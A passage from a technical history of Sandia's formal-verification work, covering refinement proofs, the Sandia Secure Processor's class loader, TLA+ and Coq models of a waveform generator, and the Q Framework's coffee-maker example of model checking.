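Winter and Boyle argue in *Proving Refinement Transformations for Deriving High-Assurance Software* that directly proving finished programs correct does not scale well as systems become more complex. They propose instead proving that small rewriting rules preserve correctness, then having a tool apply the rules automatically to turn a specification into a program. Sandia later used program transformation in its work on a Java processor.

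At the 1997 conference, Winter demonstrated his method on the same belt and turntable. The specification was to process an endless supply of plates. The method first produced a loop of seven moves: put a plate on the belt, run the belt twice, turn the table, raise it, lower it and turn it back. Rewriting rules then overlapped moves whose order makes no difference to the result. In the final version, the belt moves the next plate while the table handles the previous one. If all moves took equally long, each cycle would take three steps instead of seven.

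Two moves can give the same result in either order and still collide when a machine makes them at the same time. Winter's model therefore includes a separate list of which moves may overlap, and the guarantee depends on that list being correct. The method also assumes that the controller initiates every change and that the outcome of every move is certain.

Trains are harder to model. Winter and two colleagues wrote up a planned control system for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the commuter railway around San Francisco, as a test case for formal methods. The system was meant to run trains closer together without making them less safe. In *A refinement-based approach to developing software controllers for reactive systems*, Winter and Berg used rewriting rules to derive a train controller from a specification already written as an algorithm, which is an easier starting point than a list of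 requirements.

Other research groups tried the same case. De Groot, Hooman and colleagues (2001), in *A Survey*, explain that the controller has to cope with uncertain train positions, noise and continuous motion, none of which occur in the belt example. They compare several approaches, including Sandia's, and describe all of them as unfinished. Winter, Kapur and Fuehrer (2004), in *Formal specification and refinement of a safe train control function*, introduced a language for control algorithms that must balance competing properties such as safety and optimality. This conflict resembles the one between "always" and "never", because keeping a train in the station prevents it from hitting the one ahead but also prevents it from carrying passengers anywhere. The BART work was a research exercise, and there is no public evidence that any of the derived controllers ran on a train.

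### Checking the order of events

Kidd led a project in the immunology track that used what is now called a run-time monitor to check that critical events happened in the right order, even if a hardware or software fault had disturbed the program. The project did not try to prove the program correct.

The designer writes the permitted order as a regular expression, a compact notation for sequences. For the press, it might be

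(check-guard drive retract)\*,

where the star means any number of repetitions. A small state machine that accepts exactly these sequences becomes part of the software. The program calls it before each critical event to check that the event is allowed next, and again afterwards to update its state. If a fault made the program jump straight to "drive", the monitor would detect that no guard check had come first.

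This catches some hardware faults, whereas a proof about the code assumes that the hardware works correctly. But the monitor is software too, and a fault that stops the processor also stops the monitor. Kidd's schedule for 1996 to 1998 included a demonstration, a benchmark and a tool to generate monitors automatically, with fault correction and distributed systems to follow. Her 1997 slides explain the method but do not report how many faults it catches.

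### Evidence of use on weapon code

The program had close ties to nuclear weapons. Dalton and Kidd had both worked on weapon systems, and they described the research as serving several uses, including systems that protect nuclear weapons. *High Consequence System Surety*, a 1994 paper that Dalton co-wrote, concerns the handling of a weapon component at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons, but it predates the program and describes a general process for achieving surety, not a proof about code.

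No public document names a piece of weapon software that the program verified. The published demonstrations are research examples involving industrial equipment and trains, not work on real components. This is only weak evidence that the methods never reached a weapon, because Sandia would have had good reason not to publish such work. Even the 1997 conference, which was otherwise open to the public, restricted its tutorial on handling software from weapons projects to government employees and staff of the nuclear weapons complex.

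## The Sandia Secure Processor for weapon use control

The Sandia Secure Processor (SSP) is the clearest public link between formal methods and use control. It is a small processor that directly runs a subset of Java. Sandia planned to use it first as a component of a permissive action link (PAL) system, which locks a weapon until someone enters a code.

### The 2002 announcement

Sandia announced the processor in Sandia Lab News' *Labs develops its first custom processor, the Sandia Secure Processor*. The article is undated, but it refers to a main story about a new system for managing PAL codes. That story, Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* (2002), came out on January 11, 2002.

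The design used about 40,000 logic elements, the small building blocks of a digital chip, and could run at 50 MHz. Desktop processors of the time reached about 2,000 MHz, but Greg Wickstrom, whose department ran the project, told Sandia Lab News that speed was not the aim. Developing the processor had taken the equivalent of three full-time employees over three years, or about nine person-years. Sandia gave no figure for verifying it, because mathematical proof was still a goal. Engineers were putting the parts together and testing them in simulation, and planned to manufacture the chip in a radiation-hardened technology.

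### Why a small design helps

An engineer might prove that the press program never drives the ram with the guard open, then run it on a commercial processor. The proof assumes that the chip works as its manual describes. Manufacturers usually keep their circuit designs secret, so the engineer can test this assumption but not prove it. Sandia had the whole design of the SSP. "We can analyze it to any level of detail," said Tom Perea, the department's manager. A proof about the processor would still assume that the tools turn the design into a circuit correctly and that the factory makes the circuit correctly.

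McCoy (2000), in *An Embedded System for Safe, Secure and Reliable Execution*, argued that the choice of processor and its programming tools affects an embedded system's development more than any other decision. A Java compiler produces instructions called bytecode, which ordinary computers run using another program, the Java virtual machine. That program would need its own proof. The 2003 conference paper *Sandia secure processor* explains that the SSP does not need a virtual machine because its circuits execute bytecode directly.

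Wickstrom wanted a language that "protects programmers from themselves." A program in C can write past the end of an array and silently overwrite other data, whereas Java checks for this. Java normally reports such an error by throwing an exception, but the SSP doesn't support exception handling, so its designers have to choose another response to a failed check. Stopping the program favors the requirement that a weapon never detonate without authorization ("never"), while continuing may favor the requirement that it always work when authorized ("always").

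*Verifying Transformation Rules of the HATS High-Assurance Transformation System* (Roach and Fraij, 2004) lists other features that the SSP leaves out, including floating-point arithmetic, automatic memory recycling and multiple threads. Threads are parts of a program that run side by side, and they are a common cause of state explosion. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders.

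Ordinary Java can also load parts of a program while it is running, which is useful when the parts are spread over the internet. The SSP needs the complete program in read-only memory (ROM) before it starts, so engineers can do the loading once, in advance, and inspect the result.

Even so, the processor has far too many states to check one by one. The press needs four bits to store its state. If only 1,000 of the SSP's 40,000 logic elements store a bit, the processor has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. Verifying it would take induction or refinement.

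### From class files to a memory image

A Java program consists of classes, which bundle data with the routines that use it. A commercial compiler turns each class into a class file, and the SSP's class loader combines the class files into a ROM image, the contents of the memory that the processor runs from. A mistake in the loader could give the processor the wrong program even if the source code and the chip were correct.

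The loader's main job is to replace names with locations. A class file refers to things through a numbered table, the constant pool, whose entries often point to other entries. If the press program had a class called Press containing an integer called "counter", part of its pool might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Field: see 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Class: see 4 |
| 3 | Name and type: see 5 and 6 |
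| 4 | "Press" |
| 5 | "counter" |
| 6 | "I" (Java's code for an integer) |

To find out what entry 1 means, the loader follows the pointers:

1 ⇒ 2 3 ⇒ 4 3 ⇒ Press 3 ⇒ Press 5 6 ⇒ Press counter 6 ⇒ Press counter I.

In *An Abstract Class Loader for the SSP and its Implementation in TL*, Wickstrom, Winter and colleagues (2004) use an example with the same structure. They split the core of the loader into five steps, each putting the program into a fixed layout called a canonical form.

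| Step | What the loader does | Proof reported in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Index resolution | Replaces pointers with the names they lead to | For a simplified model |
| 2. Static fields | Gives each data item that belongs to a whole class its own memory address | None |
| 3. Instance fields | Gives each data item that every object has its own copy of a fixed position within the object | None |
| 4. Method tables | Lists the routines of each class in fixed positions | None |
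| 5. Distribution | Copies the addresses and positions to other classes that refer to them | None |

The fourth step is a good example of what can go wrong. Suppose a general class, Machine, has two routines, "stop" and "report". Press is a kind of Machine that replaces "stop" with its own version and adds "drive". The loader should build these tables:

| Position | Machine | Press |
|---|---|---|
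| 1 | Machine's stop | Press's stop |
| 2 | Machine's report | Machine's report |
| 3 | (empty) | Press's drive |

Code that handles all kinds of machines can then stop any of them by calling the routine in position 1. If the loader put "drive" first in the table for Press, the same call would lower the ram.

The requirements are easy to get wrong too. No two data items in an object may have the same position, but two four-byte numbers at positions 0 and 2 meet this requirement and still overlap. Wickstrom and colleagues therefore also require that each item has enough room. Other requirements concern efficiency. For example, a four-byte number that starts at position 2 takes two memory reads instead of one. The loader has to find an assignment of locations that satisfies C ∧ H, where C stands for all the correctness requirements and H for those of the hardware.

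Wickstrom and colleagues describe their list of requirements as incomplete, so even a full proof against it would have missed some requirements. Their published rule for instance fields also advances one position per item, whatever the item's size. This is adequate for a demonstration, but a real loader would need a more complicated rule.

The table that illustrates the fifth step in their paper contains a small example of this kind of error. It correctly lists the item C.x at address 0 in class B's pool, but lists it at address 4 in class C's own pool. Address 4 belongs to another item, C.y. This is probably a typing error, but a loader that made the same mistake would cause the program to read and write the wrong data.

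### Rewriting rules

Wickstrom and colleagues wrote the loader in TL, a language whose programs consist of rewriting rules and instructions for where to apply them. This continued Winter's earlier approach of proving small rules correct instead of whole programs. *Dependable Software through Higher-order Strategic Programming* (Winter, Roach and Fraij, 2004) points out another advantage, that an outsider can replay every step that produced the software, which isn't possible with a programmer's private reasoning.

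A simplified constant pool shows how the rules work. Entry 1 contains the text "guard" and entry 2 the text "drive". Entry 3 points to entry 2, and entry 4 points to entry 3. TL has higher-order rules, which are rules that create other rules. Here, one higher-order rule reads the pool and creates a replacement rule for each entry:

- (x 1) → (x "guard")
- (x 2) → (x "drive")
- (x 3) → (x 2)
- (x 4) → (x 3)

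Under the third rule, any entry that points to 3 should point to 2 instead. On the first pass through the pool, entry 3 becomes "drive" and entry 4 now points to 2. On the second pass, entry 4 also becomes "drive", and nothing is left to replace.

### What the ACL2 proof covers

To verify the loader, the researchers used ACL2, a theorem prover that works out many steps of a proof by itself but usually needs a person to suggest intermediate results (lemmas). The user models a program as a set of functions, which ACL2 can run and prove theorems about. Wickstrom and colleagues note that Boyer and Yu had already used ACL2's predecessor to model much of a commercial Motorola processor and verify many programs for it.

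The plan was to define, for each canonical form, a function that extracts the program's meaning. Let C₀ be the original class files, C₁ to C₅ the results of the five steps, and S₀ to S₅ the functions that extract their meanings. The loader preserves meaning if

S₀(C₀) = S₁(C₁) = S₂(C₂) = S₃(C₃) = S₄(C₄) = S₅(C₅).

The researchers could prove each equality separately and then combine them. In August 2004, Wickstrom and colleagues described their work as "only the initial steps". They had proved a lemma about the function that defines the meaning of a constant pool, but the first equality was still a conjecture.

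Roach and Fraij report a proof of that equality for the simplified pool. They first had to show that the rewriting always stops. They gave each piece of text a weight of 0 and each pointer a weight one greater than the number it points to. In the example above, the pointers to 2 and 3 weigh 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The total falls to 3 after the first pass and 0 after the second. Every pass in which a rule applies lowers the total, and the total is a whole number that can't go below zero, so the rewriting must eventually stop.

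They then showed that rewriting never changes what an entry means. The meaning of entry n is the text at the end of its chain of pointers, so entry 4 means "drive" both before and after. The theorem is that, for every well-formed pool and every n,

meaning(n, rewritten pool) = meaning(n, original pool).

A program that left the pool untouched would also satisfy this equation, much as a press that never moves satisfies its "never" requirements. The rewriting program can't leave the pool untouched if a rule applies, because it stops only when no rule does.

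The model has 22 functions and predicates, and the two proofs together needed 39 lemmas, which is a lot for a task as simple as looking up entries in a two-column table. For comparison, the code-management system that the same department delivered in 2001 contains about 160,000 lines of code, according to Sandia Lab News.

The theorem also doesn't cover real class files. It requires every pointer to lead to an earlier entry, which rules out loops, and allows only one pointer per entry. The pool for Press breaks both conditions in its first line, where entry 1 points forward to entries 2 and 3. Roach and Fraij planned to remove these restrictions next. They also entered the parsed input by hand and assumed that the parser in HATS, the system that runs the rules, was correct. The proof is about a model, so it doesn't show that the rest of HATS applies the rules as the model does.

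Besides proof, Sandia used extensive design reviews, consistency checks and separately written versions of programs, although Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on separately written versions. The commercial Java compiler was another part that had not been proved correct. Sandia's later public work on verified compilation was for C.

### The Score processor

Sandia's next Java processor, Score, was an almost complete hardware version of the Java virtual machine. In *Towards the Formal Verification of a Java Processor in Event-B*, Grant and Evans (2007) made what they called an initial attempt to model and verify it. They used Event-B, a method based on refinement in which a model consists of variables and events. Each event has a condition for when it can happen and a rule for how it changes the variables.

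Grant and Evans began with a formal specification of Java bytecode. The bytecode instruction for addition takes the top two numbers off a stack and puts back their sum. An abstract model can treat this as a single event, but a processor may need several internal steps, and a refinement proof has to show that those steps together have the same effect. This work was about the processor, whereas the ACL2 work was about the software that prepares programs for it. Combining the two would require showing that both give bytecode the same meaning.

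Earlier in 2007, *Hardware Verification and Beyond*, by Evans and Ifill, described the use of B, the method that Event-B grew out of, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads. Evans and Grant (2008) published a second version of the Score paper under the same title. A second weapons laboratory may therefore have been interested in Score, though this is not evidence that the processor went into a weapon.

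Leaving features out of the hardware also made work for programmers, because the standard Java libraries depend on some of those features. Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha developed a tool called Monarch to remove the parts of the libraries that Score could not run. Researchers there and at Sandia were still working on the problem in 2015, when they wrote *Java Source Code Analysis for API Migration to Embedded Systems*. Each library that such a tool edits is a new version that needs checking, so some of the complexity removed from the chip moves to the software.

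No public document shows that either processor has been used in a fielded weapon or PAL system. The SSP project aimed to design a real component, but the proofs about the SSP's class loader and the Event-B model of Score were research. The technical papers on the SSP from 2003 and 2004 refer only to embedded or high-consequence applications in general. The Department of Energy's public catalogue lists a 2007 Sandia talk titled *Score processor* with the note "No abstract prepared."

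## The waveform generator and the move to digital warhead electronics

Older US nuclear weapons rely mostly on analog signals and mechanical switches, while recent upgrades rely on software and programmable chips. Epifanovskaya gives two reasons for the change. The main one is that the aircraft are now digital, so a bomb has to exchange commands with a B-2 or a B-21 through a digital interface. The other is convenience. Engineers can fix a problem on a processor by changing a few lines of code and retest the design immediately, whereas changing a custom chip can take a secure factory months. Software is less convenient if they also have to redo a proof after every change.

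Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) add in *Formal Methods* that weapons need to be easier to adapt as threats change. They consider testing and simulation sufficient for aerodynamics or heat transfer, but not for digital systems. A metal part that survives at 80 and 90 degrees will almost certainly survive at 85, but a program that handles the inputs 80 and 90 correctly can still fail on 85.

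### Which warheads have new electronics

The W88 is the clearest public case. Work on replacing its arming, fuzing and firing subsystem began in 2012 (Spivey, 2026, *Updated weapons head to sea*). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the warhead programs, reached full production in 2022 (NNSA, 2025). The Pantex plant finished the last upgraded warhead in November 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *As W88 production ends, Sandia looks to next phase* describes the remaining work, mostly assessing the warheads in the stockpile and taking some apart for inspection.

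The B61-12 bomb has a new digital interface to the aircraft that carries it (The Aviationist, 2025). Sandia National Laboratories' *B61-12 system production ends, sustainment begins* dates the last B61-12 to December 2024. A variant, the B61-13, uses the same production line, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. NNSA (2026) announced in September that its Y-12 plant had made all the nuclear subassemblies needed to finish the B61-13 program.

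Other warheads are at earlier stages. Sandia LabNews' *W80-4 Life Extension Program enters production engineering* reported that Sandia would soon begin producing some custom electronics for the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA expects the first complete W80-4 in fiscal 2027. The W87-1, for a new land-based missile, and the W93, for submarines, are still in development. NNSA expects the first W93 in the early to mid-2030s.

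These announcements cover schedules and physical tests, such as dropping a weapon or burning fuel around it. They do not describe how engineers verified the new logic.

### Designing weapons for testing

Epifanovskaya argues that standard software testing is inadequate for such weapons, partly because there are too many inputs to try. Tests also usually confirm that a program does what it should, and it is much harder to show by testing that it never does what it shouldn't. Her example is Toyota, some of whose cars kept accelerating after the driver released the pedal. The first explanations were mechanical problems with pedals and floor mats, but in 2013, after hearing expert testimony, a jury found that the cause was an unforeseen state in the throttle software.

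Epifanovskaya makes two proposals, which she calls "design for test". The first is to develop all weapon software so that engineers can analyze it mathematically, starting before anyone writes code. The second is to build permanent test sensors into every weapon. Some test flights now carry weapons with added instruments, while a few carry weapons that are unaltered except that the nuclear explosive has been removed. The second kind returns no data on how the warhead performed. With permanent sensors, a single flight could test an otherwise unaltered weapon and return that data, and malware could no longer detect a test by the extra circuitry. She was on a team that designed a prototype sensor of this kind in 2013.

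The two proposals conflict slightly, because permanent sensors would add electronics to every weapon, and someone would have to prove that the sensors cannot interfere with the rest of the weapon.

### Checking programmable chips

Many of the new designs use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips full of small logic blocks that the customer connects after manufacture. Sandia National Laboratories' *More-reliable Methods of Verification for FPGA-based Digital Systems* (2012) lists weapon life-extension programs among the users. One attraction is security, because the chip leaves the factory without the customer's design on it. But the customer relies on the vendor's software to turn the design into connections, and that step can introduce vulnerabilities.

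Engineers mostly checked such designs by simulation. Sandia's example is a circuit that adds two numbers. Its simulation times match a rate of about a million additions per second:

| Bits in each number | Input combinations | Time to simulate them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | Under a millisecond |
| 8 | 65,536 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | Over an hour |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |

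An adder is easy to verify because its output depends only on its current inputs, while a memory's output also depends on everything written to it before. Sandia's early work on memories ran into state explosion, and Hulin and Hu explain in *Complete Formal Verification of Stateful Designs for High Consequence Systems* how they got around it.

They wanted to prove that a read returns the stored value, that a write changes only the word at the chosen address, and that stored values stay within range. With their first version of these properties, the model checker NuSMV could handle about 12 words, and they stopped an attempt at 16 words after three days. The limit was low partly because they had written a separate property for every possible value of every word. Comparing values bit by bit needed far fewer properties and raised the limit to about 600 bits, or less than 100 bytes.

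Hulin and Hu solved this by splitting the memory into pieces. They used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that if two smaller memories have the three properties, so does the memory made by joining them. NuSMV then only had to check the small pieces, and the total time grew linearly with the memory's size instead of exponentially. This works because the words of a memory don't affect each other, which is also why one proof about the invented press covers ten of them. The method would not work for ten presses that shared a power supply and had to take turns. The memory was a generic model, not a Sandia component.

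By 2016 Sandia was also using commercial model checkers on its custom chips. Michnovicz (2016), in *Formal Verification of Digial ASICs*, calls this a success. The checks proved critical requirements and found rare cases that led to bug fixes after the traditional verification had finished. But he says the requirements were often too vague or general to express formally.

He illustrates this with an invented chip that displays a temperature until it receives a "stop temperature display" command. The requirement is that no other command shall affect the temperature subsystem. The assertion language cannot express "shall not affect", and "temperature subsystem" assumes a particular internal layout. An engineer can instead prove that, until the stop command arrives, the display depends only on the temperature sensor. The tools could not prove even this directly, so the engineer had to break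 it into many small properties of individual registers and then argue informally that together they implied the original property. Michnovicz called the resulting documents "proof by intimidation". One remedy he suggested was to create designs by refinement, so that the requirements would hold by construction.

### The Arbitrary Waveform Generator

Sandia had already tried this on the Arbitrary Waveform Generator (AWG), a circuit that stores a pattern and later plays it back as a timed signal. *Verification by way of refinement* (Johnson-Freyd, Hulette and Ariola, 2016) presents the AWG's formal design history. It describes the AWG as a real circuit, headed for production silicon, in a high-consequence system that Sandia was building. It does not call the AWG a weapon part, and it notes that a musical alarm clock could use the same function.

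They wrote the specification in TLA+, a language based on the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA). An action is a formula that relates the values before a step to the values after it, which are marked with a prime. For the press, the action "counter′ = counter + 1" increases the counter by one.

The first model of the AWG leaves out almost everything. It has four variables: the memory, the output, a "ready" flag, and a status that is either valid or invalid. It does not define patterns, except that one of them is the empty pattern. There are five actions:

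| Action | When it can happen | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | Not ready | Sets "ready" to true and picks a status; if the status is valid, empties the memory |
| Write | Ready and valid | Stores a pattern in the memory |
| Run | Ready and valid | Moves the pattern from the memory to the output |
| Flush | Ready and valid | Empties the memory and the output |
| Reset | Always | Sets "ready" to false and empties the output; the memory and status may take any value |

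The simplest property is the type invariant, which is that each variable always has a value of the right kind. The memory, for example, always holds a pattern. Two more properties are that a reset is always possible and that the three commands are possible exactly when the device is ready and valid. The last is a liveness property, meaning that something must eventually happen:

ready = false ⇝ ready = true,

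where ⇝ means "leads to". The device can't stay unready forever.

The five actions alone don't guarantee this, because TLA always allows "stuttering" steps, in which nothing changes. A device that never did anything would therefore satisfy every rule in the table. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues add a condition called weak fairness, which requires Initialize to happen eventually if it remains possible.

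The liveness property does not guarantee that a real device will become usable. A device that was reset continually would presumably never become ready, but the fairness condition excludes such runs from the model. Initialize may also set the status to invalid. The device then counts as "ready", which satisfies the property, but it accepts no commands and can only be reset. This is presumably deliberate, since the status line also carries error codes. Anyone who needs the circuit always to work would have to prove separately that the status becomes valid.

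### Two refinements

Stuttering makes it possible to add detail. Suppose an abstract press counts its strokes, and its specification requires the count to go up at every step. A detailed press that first opens a valve would break this rule, because the count doesn't change during that step. In TLA the specification would be

□[count′ = count + 1]\_count,

which means that at every step the count either goes up by one or stays the same. The valve can now have a step of its own. Johnson-Freyd (2015), in *Refinement and Composition in Formal Modeling of Temporal Systems*, makes the same point with a vending machine that takes coins one at a time.

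TLA treats refinement as logical implication. If the detailed specification implies the abstract one, every property of the abstract specification also holds for the detailed one, including liveness. Once the abstract specification includes a fairness condition, a press that never moves no longer counts as a valid refinement.

The first refinement of the AWG adds commands. Run happens without a request in the abstract model, but in the refined model the device accepts a request and becomes busy, carries out the command, reports that it is done, and becomes ready for another. Only carrying out the command changes the memory or the output, so the other steps count as stuttering in the abstract model. The refinement's own liveness property is that a busy device eventually becomes ready for another command.

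The second refinement makes playback gradual. It starts again from the abstract model and ignores commands. The memory now holds a sequence, and a new variable records whether the device is recording or playing. To prove that this is a refinement, Johnson-Freyd and colleagues needed a mapping from each detailed state to an abstract one. For a pattern with the three elements A, B and C, it works like this:

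| Step | Detailed memory | Detailed output | Abstract memory | Abstract output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before playback | A B C | empty | A B C | empty |
| Start playing | A B C | empty | A B C | empty |
| Play A | B C | A | A B C | empty |
| Play B | C | A B | A B C | empty |
| Play C | empty | A B C | A B C | empty |
| Stop playing | empty | A B C | empty | A B C |

The abstract state changes only in the last row, where it changes exactly as Run requires. All the earlier steps are stuttering.

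According to the paper's prose description, starting playback leaves the output as it is. If an earlier pattern X were still in the output, the mapping would make the abstract memory change from A B C to X A B C, which none of the five actions allows. The version that Coq accepted presumably rules this out, perhaps by emptying the output first.

### From model checking to proof in Coq

To check their properties with the TLA+ model checker, Johnson-Freyd and colleagues had to replace the undefined patterns with a small, finite set, and the result applied only to that set. A small set may well be enough, because the model only copies patterns and compares them with the empty one, but showing this would take a proof. The model checker also gave no evidence for its answer, so engineers had to trust a complicated program.

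Combining the models was also a problem. Each refinement had already required restating almost the whole abstract model, and a complete model would have required writing it all out again.

They therefore built a version of TLA, called TLACoq, inside the proof assistant Coq. Proofs in TLACoq can treat the patterns as a parameter, so a theorem holds for any set of patterns that contains an empty pattern and in which each pattern either equals the empty one or doesn't. The second condition has to be stated because Coq's logic doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Coq's kernel, a small core program, checks each finished proof, so the tools that helped to find the proof need not be trustworthy.

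Invariants are proved by induction, and the proofs can ignore stuttering steps because those steps change nothing. As a demonstration, the paper proves that the hour on a 12-hour clock always lies between 1 and 12. Coq proves the base case automatically, but for the induction step the user has to supply the fact that the remainder after dividing by 12 is at least 0 and less than 12.

To combine the refinements, Johnson-Freyd and colleagues paired up the states of the two models. Let f and g be the mappings that turn a command state c and a playback state m into abstract states. The states of the combined model are the pairs

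(c, m) with f(c) = g(m),

and its specification is that c obeys the command model and m obeys the playback model. Without the condition f(c) = g(m), the combined device would have two separate status lines that could disagree. The combined model refines both of the others by definition, so nobody has to write it out in full. Joseph Goguen had proposed combining components in this general way more than 20 years earlier, using category theory, but Johnson-Freyd and colleagues found no earlier use of it with TLA.

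A combined model can still permit unwanted behavior. Its two halves have to agree only on the abstract state, which doesn't change until playback ends. As the paper describes the models, the *end* of playback has to coincide with carrying out a Run command, but nothing seems to stop playback from starting before the command arrives. In the abstract model, a pattern reaches the output only through Run. This property carries over only to the abstract output, which stays empty while the detailed output is already playing. A requirement such as "no output before a Run command" therefore has to be stated and proved for the detailed output. Yakhnis and Yakhnis's method from the 1990s had the same weakness.

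### What the exercise cost and found

The paper does not report the length of the proofs or the hours they took. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues estimate that the time saved later in the project justified the effort of specification and model checking, but they exclude the Coq proofs, which needed more human input, from that estimate. They thought a model checker built inside Coq could have proved many of the same properties more or less automatically.

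Most of the benefit they describe came from writing the specification. Experts in formal methods worked on it with the circuit's engineers, which clarified details of the original requirements document that they might otherwise have missed. It also made them work out early how the high-level design behaved. They believe programmers or testers would otherwise have run into these questions later, when the design would have been much harder to change. The paper doesn't list the unclear requirements, but it does distinguish Flush from Reset, which have nearly the same purpose. The device has to flush only when it is ready for commands, but it has to be able to reset in any state, so a designer can't build the two in the same way.

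The AWG was a real component, but the proofs are about models from its design stage. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues state that nobody had certified the implementation, and they leave linking the models to the circuit for future work.

### Verifying old systems

According to Johnson-Freyd and colleagues, Sandia had often applied formal methods only after a system was finished, and in 2016 it was still working on verification problems for systems it had first deployed 30 years earlier. They blame the delay on a lack of specifications that are both accurate and simple enough to use in a proof.

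Armstrong and colleagues describe how to recover a specification "forensically" from firmware that nobody fully understands. Often the engineers know what the program should do but have no list of what it must never do. They propose a specification, try to prove that the program meets it, revise the specification when the proof fails, and repeat.

The recovered specification may include the program's mistakes. For example, an old press controller might stay in Wait when the operator releases the only button being pressed. Engineers can't tell from the code alone whether the programmers intended this or forgot the case, and after 30 years there may be nobody left to ask.

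Even with a recent design, only the designers may know how a circuit was meant to be used. Punnoose (2020), in *Ensuring completeness of formal verification with Gap Free Verification*, reports an arithmetic circuit whose result changed if its inputs changed during a calculation. This looked like a bug, but the designers had never intended anyone to use the circuit that way.

### Hardware checks by 2023

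Engineers usually write formal properties for chips as SystemVerilog assertions, which are short statements in a circuit design language. For the press, "drive |-> G" means that whenever the ram drives, the guard is closed at the same tick. A model checker can test whether the circuit design satisfies the assertion.

Engineers also need to know when they have written enough assertions. The assertion "drive |-> G" allows a controller to drive whenever the guard is closed, even when nobody is pressing the buttons. Punnoose used a commercial tool that looks for such gaps. Starting from reset, it checks that the assertions cover every possible sequence of inputs and fix the value of every output at all times. Given only this assertion, it would report that nothing determines "drive" while the guard is closed.

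On Sandia's designs, the tool found outputs that no assertion checked and a sequence of two consecutive operations that the assertions did not cover. These were gaps in the checking, not necessarily bugs in the circuits. A complete set of assertions can still be wrong, because the tool doesn't check whether they match what the designers want.

Morris Wright and colleagues describe the state of the hardware work in July 2023. A special-purpose foundry makes the chips with fairly large features to resist radiation, which keeps them slow. Sandia had full formal specifications for its next-generation processor, based on the open RISC-V instruction set, and for the AXI bus, a standard connection between the parts of a chip. The aim is to show that the specification matches the implementation in every possible behavior. Much of the work went into making sure the specifications themselves were complete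 and free of bugs.

Other parts of the chips, specific to each controller, had no such specifications yet. They needed a chain of refinements like the one Sandia was using for firmware, which nobody had written. In the meantime, engineers translated the system specification into assertions by hand. They checked these either with a model checker or by running the design on random inputs within set limits, which is a form of testing and does not prove that the assertions always hold.

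## The Q Framework, from written requirements to checked C code

In 2023, Sandia already had the chain of refinements for firmware, the program stored inside a controller, but still lacked it for parts of its chips. For firmware, it uses a set of tools called the Q Framework, or Q. *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C* (Pollard, 2024) dates the start of the project to 2017.

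*Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares Sandia's controllers to dishwashers. Both are simple machines, but the controllers have to meet many complicated requirements. *Q* (Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of the framework, using a coffee maker as its example.

### From a Word document to a state machine

Sandia's designers write requirements in English in Microsoft Word and add informal diagrams. One requirement for the coffee maker is that it must never go back to asking for confirmation once the coffee is done. Each requirement has an identifier. At the end of the process, scripts use the identifiers to report in the Word document which requirements have passed.

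An analyst then draws the state machine by hand in Stateflow, a commercial tool for designing and simulating such diagrams. The customer inserts a coin and has a button that switches between "confirm" and "cancel". The variable "brew" counts the ticks spent brewing.

| State | Condition | Next state | Change to brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | coin inserted | Confirm | none |
| Confirm | confirmed | Brewing | set to 0 |
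| Confirm | canceled | Ready | none |
| Brewing | canceled, brew below 2 | Confirm | none |
| Brewing | brew equal to 2 | Ready | set to 0 |
| Brewing | brew below 2 | Brewing | goes up by 1 |

Stateflow checks each state's conditions in a fixed order, here from top to bottom. The machine dispenses the coffee when it goes from Brewing to Ready. A second state machine runs in parallel and represents a customer who keeps paying and confirming forever.

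Stateflow has no official mathematical definition, so strictly speaking nobody can prove anything about a Stateflow diagram. *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software* (Armstrong and Hulette, 2019) defines a restricted version mathematically. In this version, for example, an arrow may cross only one level of nesting at a time. A tool called QSpeckler translates the restricted diagrams into QSpec, Sandia's own text format. A compiler called QLang then turns the QSpec file into a model for a model checker and a set of contracts for the C code.

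QLang produces neither of these until it has proved that the QSpec file is self-consistent. The published file for the coffee maker declares that brew runs from 1 to 20, even though the machine sets it to 0. This is presumably a slip in an illustration, but the check should catch this kind of contradiction.

### Checking the model

The analyst also writes each requirement as a formula, again by hand. Q accepts ordinary temporal logic and a variant called computation tree logic (CTL), which can distinguish between what happens in every possible future and what happens in at least one. AG means "in every state on every path", and EF means "in some state on at least one path". The requirement about confirmation becomes

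AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2),

where ! means "not" and & means "and". The model checker NuSMV searches for a reachable state that breaks it. There is none, as long as brew starts below 2, because the machine can leave Brewing for Confirm only while brew is below 2.

Suppose the designer had forgotten this condition and let the customer cancel at any time. NuSMV would then return a counterexample like this one:

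| Step | State | brew | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready | 0 | inserts a coin |
| 2 | Confirm | 0 | confirms |
| 3 | Brewing | 0 | waits |
| 4 | Brewing | 1 | waits |
| 5 | Brewing | 2 | cancels |
| 6 | Confirm | 2 | |

In the counterexample, the coffee is ready, but the machine prompts for confirmation again instead of dispensing it. QSpeckler can turn the counterexample into a Stateflow test case, which the designer can replay on the original diagram. Sometimes the replay shows that the error is in the analyst's formula rather than the diagram.

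A formula can also be wrong without producing a counterexample. The second requirement that Pollard and colleagues give is that after taking a coin, the machine should eventually dispense coffee. Their formula for it is

coin -> EF (state = ready).

NuSMV evaluates a formula in the initial state, and the coffee maker starts in Ready. EF includes the present, so the formula is already true before anything happens. A machine that kept the coin and never moved again would pass. Putting AG in front would apply the formula at every moment, but a customer who cancels also gets back to Ready, without any coffee. A better version would be

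AG (state = confirm -> EF (state = brewing & brew = 2)),

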